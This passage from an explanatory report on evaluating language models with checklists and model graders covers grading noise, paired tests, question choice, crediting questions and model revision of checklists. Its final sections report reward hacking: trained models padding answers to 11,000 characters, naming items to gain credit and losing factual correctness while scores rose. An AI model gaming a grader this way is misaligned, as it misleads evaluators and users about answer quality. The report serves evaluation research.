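The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected several responses to each prompt and had a panel of models grade each response three times. Depending on the model under test, the standard deviation from new responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the standard deviation from regrading, so here too money is better spent on new responses than on new gradings. To separate the two sources of variation, an evaluator first calculates $\sigma_G^2$, the variance between gradings of the same response. The variance between the responses' average scores still contains some grading noise, so the evaluator subtracts $\sigma_G^2/k$ from it, where $k$ is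 the number of gradings per response, to get $\sigma_R^2$, the variance from new responses.

Repeated grading makes more sense when prompts are expensive. Suppose each new prompt, with its checklist and one response, costs $c$, and each grading costs $g$. For a given budget, the most precise average comes from setting the number of gradings close to

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c}{g}\cdot\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_R^2}}$$

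With the standard deviations above, one grading per response is best if a prompt costs five times as much as a grading, and four or five are best if it costs a hundred times as much. An evaluator whose experts spend hours on each checklist could therefore justify several gradings. Repeated grading improves only the precision of the score. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined three or five gradings by the same model on their chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points and GPT-5.4 nano's fell by 2 to 4 points.

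Repeated grading is also worthwhile when individual scores matter, as in an exam. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash graded 435 students' geometry exams four times on 28 yes/no criteria. The share of students who met each criterion hardly changed, yet only 49% of the students got the same total every time. A flip rate of just 2.5% per criterion would be enough to cause this if flips were independent and never cancelled out. Grading more students would not help a student near the pass mark, but grading that student's exam more times would.

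### Is one model really better than another?

Grading noise can be as large as the small gaps between models' scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the size of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. *MÖVE* therefore recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers.

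A proper test of the gap between two models compares their scores prompt by prompt. Hard prompts tend to lower both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared difficulty. A paired permutation test then measures how surprising the average difference would be if the models were equally good. In that case, each prompt's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so a program flips the signs at random thousands of times and recalculates the average each time. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed one.

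The number of prompts limits how small a p-value such a test can produce. If model A beats model B on all four prompts, there are 16 ways to assign signs to the four score differences. Two of them, all positive and all negative, give an average as extreme as the real one. The p-value is therefore 2/16, or 0.125, which isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Resampling by prompt (a bootstrap) gives a confidence interval for the gap between the models. From 65 prompts, a program draws 65 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the average score difference. It does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each prompt's difference includes random variation from both the response and the grading, so the interval accounts for all three terms of the variance formula.

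The program must draw whole prompts, not single verdicts, because verdicts on the same response are related. With 14 questions per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between their differences, treating every verdict as independent would give a standard error about half its real size. For the same reason, the evaluator should average any repeated gradings for each prompt before the program draws the prompts.

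Rao and Callison-Burch used both methods on ResearcherBench to compare two AI systems that search the literature and write research reports, OpenAI DeepResearch and Gemini DeepResearch. Two graders each judged one report per system on the 65 prompts, once:

| Grader | OpenAI's score | Gemini's score | Gap before rounding | 95% interval | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.620 | 0.692 | 0.073 | 0.027 to 0.117 | 0.003 |
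| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.771 | 0.810 | 0.039 | −0.025 to 0.097 | 0.219 |

In the first row, the paired interval for the gap under Sonnet is well above zero, even though the two systems' separate confidence intervals overlap (0.569 to 0.670 and 0.640 to 0.741). Pairing helps because the two sets of scores are related. If they were unrelated, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.07 instead of 0.045.

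The interval in the second row includes zero, but it also includes Sonnet's estimate of 0.073, so the row doesn't show that the systems are equally good, and the two graders' results don't clearly conflict. If the true gap were 0.039 and the differences varied as much as they did here, the evaluator would need about 300 prompts for an 80% chance of a significant result. Favouritism doesn't explain the lead, since Google's system had a smaller lead with Google's grader than with Sonnet.

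Gemini 3 Flash scored OpenAI's system 0.15 higher than Sonnet did, a difference far too large to come from random grading noise averaged over 65 prompts. The two graders seem to apply different standards, so regrading with either one probably wouldn't resolve their disagreement. They picked the same best system out of three on only 57% of prompts, compared with 33% by chance. Expert verdicts on a sample of the questions where the graders disagree would be more useful than running either grader again.

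## How far does the score depend on which questions were chosen?

The choice of questions can change a score far more than regrading does, and it can determine which of two models scores higher. Gerek and colleagues describe a checklist as a sample of a task's requirements, so a score can be wrong because the checklist omits real requirements or includes false ones, or because the grader misjudged a response.

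### The same reports with different questions

Asgari and colleagues kept the responses and the grader fixed and changed the questions. They invented 12 cloud-computing systems, each with an inventory of its settings, for an AI agent to inspect for security problems. Each inventory had two planted problems and several minor ones that a report could mention or leave out. In one system, payroll files were open to the public and logging was off, so nobody could tell who had read them.

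Each system came with two correct reports and four flawed ones. The flaws were a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem placed on the wrong resource and an overstated danger. One of the researchers wrote six questions per system, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve. A report passed only if Claude Sonnet 5.5, the grader, answered Yes to everything. The table shows the share of the 24 correct reports that passed, with the questions presented in three ways:

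| Questions | Yes/no checklist | One paragraph, judged as a whole | Each question scored 1 to 5, passing at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six hand-written | 95.8% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Twelve model-written | 4.2% | 4.2% | 8.3% |

Sonnet caught every flawed report in all six cases. Across Sonnet, Haiku and Opus as graders, the hand-written checklist passed 95.8% to 100% of correct reports, while the model-written one passed 0% to 4.2%. Nearly all the questions that correct reports failed asked for something the task didn't require, such as a recommendation to close public access to the payroll files. The first four questions on the model's list passed only 20.8% of correct reports on their own, so the list's length wasn't the main problem.

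The hand-written questions had an advantage, because their author knew which problems were planted. Opus saw only the inventory, and nobody told it that advice on fixing problems was optional. Many security teams would want that advice. The experiment therefore shows only what happens when the question writer doesn't know the evaluator's standard, not that models write bad questions in general.

The choice of grader can affect a checklist score. In *The Patent Lottery*, a Claude model and a GPT model differed by 17 percentage points on the same five questions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that the grader should be checked last when a checklist seems too strict or too lenient, but this is too strong because all their graders were Claude models. Even the Claude models disagreed widely when they gave general ratings from 1 to 5 and only a 5 passed. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet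 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

The researchers repeated the test on two datasets with human labels. They took 146 conversation summaries from SummEdits, half of them consistent with the conversation. The 160 responses they took from RAGTruth were based on news stories or retrieved passages, and half were faithful to the source. Opus wrote ten general questions for each dataset, in order of importance. Sonnet also gave a free-form verdict without using any questions.

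| Grading method | SummEdits: consistent passed | SummEdits: inconsistent caught | RAGTruth: faithful passed | RAGTruth: unfaithful caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| First 3 questions | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| First 6 questions | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| All 10 questions | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On RAGTruth, increasing the number of questions from three to ten caused another 36% of the faithful responses to fail, but caught hardly any additional unfaithful ones. More than half of the 40 faithful question-answering responses failed one question, which forbids conclusions beyond what the source directly supports. For example, one response explained that Oracle has two chief executives because its founder stepped down. According to the passages, he named two successors, and the human annotators accepted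 the explanation, but the grader gave the response two No answers.

### What carries over to a yes rate

All-must-pass scoring makes the effect of bad questions look larger, because one unreasonable question can fail every correct response. When Sonnet received the ten RAGTruth questions as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75.0% of faithful responses instead of 41.2%.

In a larger set of 108 security reports, a draft checklist by Opus passed 5.6% of the correct ones. Allowing one No raised this to 69.4% without changing any of the grader's answers. The looser rule can also pass flawed reports. For the system with the payroll files, four of the six flawed reports got exactly one No on the hand-written checklist, so those four would pass.

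The larger set adds three reports per system, graded against an inventory with one extra problem that the question writers never saw. One of the three repeats an earlier correct report word for word but counts as flawed because it misses the extra problem. Asgari and colleagues list every verdict for the payroll system, and the yes rates below are calculated from that list. The last column uses a nine-question checklist that Opus produced by revising the hand-written one four times.

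| Report | Hand-written checklist | Opus's revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three correct reports | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Misses the extra problem | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Misses the logging problem | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Overstates the danger | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Two reports with an invented problem | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Puts the public files on the wrong account | 0.33 | 0.22 |

If a report must get a yes on every question to pass, the revised checklist is useless because every report fails. The yes rate still ranks the correct reports above four of the six flawed ones. But a correct report scores 1.00 on the original checklist and 0.67 on the revised one, so yes rates from different checklists aren't comparable.

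An unreasonable question does little harm to the ranking if no response satisfies it. Adding three such questions to a list of six multiplies every yes rate by 6/9, which shrinks the gaps between responses but keeps their order. The order can change when only some responses satisfy the extra questions. A report that missed the logging problem but satisfied all three extra questions would score 8/9, while a correct report that satisfied none of them would score 6/9.

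Model-written questions can still rank models well. Gerek and colleagues used them to score 7,291 code changes from fifteen systems by the weighted share of yes answers. When one change passed a task's software tests and another failed, the passing change scored higher about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking the systems by the scores of their failing changes alone correlated at 0.968 with ranking them by test success. This may not hold for advice or essays, because questions about code are unusually concrete.

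Who wrote the questions affects the scores for individual prompts more than the average score. In *RubricRAG*, the rank correlation between scores from model-written and human-written checklists was 0.33 to 0.55, depending on how the model wrote them. Yet the best methods came within 5% of the human-written checklists' average score over all prompts. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that two checklists measure the same thing.

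### Giving each question credit or blame

When deciding which questions to keep, an evaluator needs to know what each one contributes. If a response must pass every question, counting each question's No answers is a misleading way to judge this, because three No answers for the same response identify only one flawed response.

Asgari and colleagues share each failed response equally among the questions that failed it. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Imagine adding the questions to an empty checklist in random order. The response fails as soon as the first question with a No arrives, and each such question is equally likely to be first. If $F$ is the set of questions answered No, each question in $F$ gets a share of

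$$\frac{1}{|F|}$$

and all others get zero. The share counts as credit if the response really is flawed and as blame if it is correct. The researchers illustrate this with four questions and five responses:

| Response | True label | Questions answered No | Shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Flawed | A | A gets 1 credit |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | A and B get 1/2 credit each |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D get 1/3 credit each |
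| 4 | Correct | D | D gets 1 blame |
| 5 | Correct | None | None |

A's total credit is 1.5, B's is 0.83, and C and D have 0.33 each. These add up to 3, the number of flawed responses caught. Deleting A would let flawed response 1 pass, so A has a unique catch. Deleting B or C alone changes no result. Deleting D lets the correct response 4 pass, and the checklist still catches all three flawed responses, so D should be deleted.

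Each question's share depends on the other questions in the list. Either B or C can be deleted safely, but if both are deleted, D becomes the only question that catches response 3. The evaluator therefore has to recalculate the shares after every deletion. A question with no credit may still detect a serious flaw that none of the labelled responses has.

For a yes rate, every No costs the same $1/m$ on a list of $m$ questions, so no sharing is needed. Let $a_j$ be the share of correct responses that get a Yes on question $j$, and $b_j$ the share of flawed ones. The gap between the average scores of correct and flawed responses is

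$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(a_j-b_j)$$

In the example, $a_j-b_j$ is 0.67 for A and B, 0.33 for C and −0.17 for D. These average to a gap of 0.375. Deleting D widens the gap to 0.56, so D is a bad question under either rule. Deleting B narrows it to 0.28, even though B is redundant under all-must-pass. An evaluator who reports yes rates should therefore not decide which questions to delete by unique catches alone.

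### What happened when models revised the questions

Asgari and colleagues asked a model to review a checklist for gaps and ambiguities, without showing it any labelled reports. They tried four rounds of this from two starting points, one of which was the hand-written checklist.

The other was Opus's own draft, revised after Opus was given 36 reports, each labelled only pass or fail, along with the grader's verdicts. Opus inferred from the labels that advice on fixes was optional, and it added an open question on whether the report mentions every other weakness in the inventory. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to about 83%, and the checklist still caught every flaw it had caught before.

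The table shows the share of correct reports that passed after models revised the hand-written checklist, and the share of missed extra problems that were caught after models revised the label-taught checklist.

| Reviser | Hand-written: correct reports passed | Label-taught: missed extra problems caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before revision | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 6% | 25% |
| Opus, second run | 11% | 8% |
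| Sonnet | 64% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, keeping the number of questions fixed | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging questions | 100% | 100% |

The revisers made the hand-written checklist too strict, mostly by requiring advice on fixes. They made the label-taught checklist miss omissions. Opus deleted the open question, which it called "the vague completeness check" in one of its notes. Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a list of expected weaknesses. The fall from 12 catches to 1 or 3 is clear, but only 12 reports missed an extra problem, so the differences between revisers in the last column are uncertain.

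One round of review also undid much of what had been learned from human labels on the other datasets. The pass rate fell from 78% to 55% for consistent SummEdits summaries and from 71% to 46% for faithful RAGTruth responses.

Across all revisions of the security checklists, the models deleted 186 questions, of which 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had any blame. These counts overstate the damage because a program matched old and new questions by similar wording, so a question that a model had merged or heavily rewritten could count as deleted. The label-taught checklists lost catches only on reports that missed an extra problem. The revised questions still caught all 60 of the other flawed reports, so the harmful change was losing or narrowing the open question.

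A model can't easily find such mistakes by writing its own tests. In another experiment, a model wrote 72 test reports with the verdict each should get, and the grader's verdicts matched at least 71 of these in every round. But after three rounds, the checklist still passed only 5.6% of the genuinely correct reports, because the model had written its "correct" test reports to the same mistaken standard.

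### Which safeguards held

Asgari and colleagues then tested four rules for accepting revisions:

- **Regression test:** reject a revision that does clearly worse on labelled reports. This restored the original checklist in nine of ten cases. In the tenth, the labelled reports came from systems where the damage didn't show, and the share of correct reports passed elsewhere fell from 96% to 71%.
- **Freezing:** never delete or rewrite a question that came from a person or from labels, and block new ones that fail most reports. This kept every catch of a missed extra problem, but harmful new questions that failed only a minority of reports got through.
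- **Credit and blame:** keep questions with a unique catch and block new ones with blame. This limited strictness but often allowed the deletion of the open question, because each system had only one report that could show its value.
- **Freezing plus credit and blame:** this kept nine of the ten checklists within 5 points of their starting quality.

The combined rule worked less well on SummEdits, where it recovered about half of the lost passes. It also mostly just returned the checklist to where it started, which an evaluator could achieve by not asking for the revision. Limiting a model to deleting and merging questions did no harm on the security reports and little on RAGTruth, but lost 8 points on SummEdits. A few dozen labelled responses seem more useful than more rounds of review.

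### Qualities nobody asked about

A checklist can't lower a response's score for a fault that no question covers. The report that missed the extra security problem scored 1.00 on the hand-written checklist, and every verdict was right. The delay email could also run to ten paragraphs and keep its yes rate, since none of the six questions is about length.

Checklists tend to cover what a response should include more than what it should leave out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 12,956 questions by what the grader has to check. Questions that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, where physicians wrote the questions, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. The imbalance is understandable, because it is much easier to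 list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead.

An open question can catch some of what the other questions miss. The one that Opus added after seeing labels caught every missed extra problem, and none of the questions added in that round failed a correct report. Checklist questions are usually supposed to be specific, but here the grader could compare the report with the full inventory. Without such a source, "Is anything important missing?" would probably get much less reliable answers.

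Another check is to have people compare some pairs of responses without seeing the checklist. If they often prefer the response with the lower yes rate, their reasons may point to a missing question.

### One flaw, several lost points

Overlapping questions count the same flaw more than once. On the label-taught checklist for the payroll system, a report that invented a public container got three Noes out of eight, for a yes rate of 0.63, while a report that missed the logging problem got one No and scored 0.88. The penalty here depends on how many questions happened to touch the flaw, although the evaluator may well think that inventing a problem is three times as bad as missing one.

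*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* proposes removing redundant questions and then reducing the weights of those whose verdicts tend to move together. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts, the weights are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. This needs no human labels. If all verdicts have the same variance, three nearly identical questions get a combined weight of about 1.7 times that of one unrelated question, instead of 3 times. The method therefore reduces double counting without eliminating it.

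The gain from reweighting was modest. When GPT-4o used the improved questions to choose the better response in each of 350 difficult pairs, it was right 70.0% of the time with equal weights and 73.3% with adjusted weights. The choice of questions mattered much more. With questions it had written from the prompt alone, GPT-4o was right 42.9% of the time, which was worse than the 55.6% it scored without a checklist.

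*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has language models write questions from the viewpoints of several roles. It argues for removing only exact duplicates, because similar requirements from different roles may be a sign of importance. This is reasonable when the viewpoints are independent, as a doctor's and a patient's might be. It is weaker when one model plays every role, since the similarity may only reflect that model's tendencies. If a requirement matters more, giving a single question a larger weight makes its extra influence on the score explicit.

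### Good responses of an unforeseen kind

Questions can also describe one good solution so closely that other good solutions lose points. Gerek and colleagues told their model to write only questions that any correct code change could satisfy. Even so, among changes that passed the tests, those that resembled the project's recorded solution scored higher. The difference was largest on questions about which files and functions to change.

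The same can happen to the delay email. A response that offers a similar product for delivery tomorrow might please the customer more than any other, yet get a No on "Does it say how to cancel the order?" That No would be correct, so checking the grader's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Finding it requires reading a sample of low-scoring responses and judging whether they are bad or just take an approach the checklist didn't anticipate.

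### Training a model to satisfy a checklist

Missing questions matter more once developers train a model to raise its checklist score, because training rewards the easiest ways to earn a Yes. Such training can still improve the model's responses. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using checklists generated for 130,000 real user requests. A larger model scored both responses in each pair from 0 to 100 on each question, with code checking exact requirements, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to prefer the response with the higher weighted average.

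The trained model improved on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, the share of requirements met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. InFoBench also uses a checklist, but the model's win rate in general comparisons with GPT-4 rose too, from 51.3% to 54.6% on one benchmark and from 33.5% to 36.2% on another. When the same larger model rated responses without a checklist, training on its ratings lowered the InFoBench score to 76.1%, so the questions seem to have helped.

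The choice of questions affected these gains. When the questions were written from the request alone, the model met every constraint on 72.8% of the prompts in one benchmark, compared with 75.3% when the question writer had also seen responses of varying quality. In early trials, the model sometimes learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added to every checklist a question asking whether the response directly addresses the request without unnecessary information.

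Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished between exploiting the grader and exploiting the checklist. They trained a small model on medical and science prompts with either a weak or a strong grader, then had three leading models check its responses. With the weak grader on medical prompts, the share of newly earned credit that all three models rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the trained model's score on HealthBench kept rising.

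But the strong grader didn't make up for questions missing from the checklist. On medical prompts, the three leading models chose the trained model's responses 85.8% of the time when they used the checklist, but chose the original model's responses 78.4% of the time without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

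*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that the choice of questions can reverse a comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists with a weighted sum of verdicts, which is close to a yes rate. One grader then used two sets of HealthBench questions to score the model before and after training. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the questions specific to each prompt, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set that physicians had agreed on, about whether the response gets the important decisions right.

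The trained model's responses were four times as long, and its reply to "My baby has a fever" was almost 11,000 characters. A test on the original model's answers helps explain why. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the training score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore make up for leaving out important advice by naming more items.

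The researchers attribute the low second score more to the weighted sum than to the questions. When they kept the wording but gave credit for a group of questions only if all of them passed, the second score rose to 34.9. Making responses 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. How the verdicts are combined clearly matters, but it can't explain the whole drop, because 34.9 is still far below the original 54.1. Questions that never penalise burying the main advice probably account for some of the remaining gap.

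The same kind of training worked well for writing. It raised the score on one writing benchmark from 49.2 to 64.6, and two graders without a checklist preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. A higher score after checklist training may therefore reflect real progress or points that were easy to gain. To tell which, an evaluator needs questions the developers didn't train on, preferably about different qualities, and some comparisons made without any checklist.
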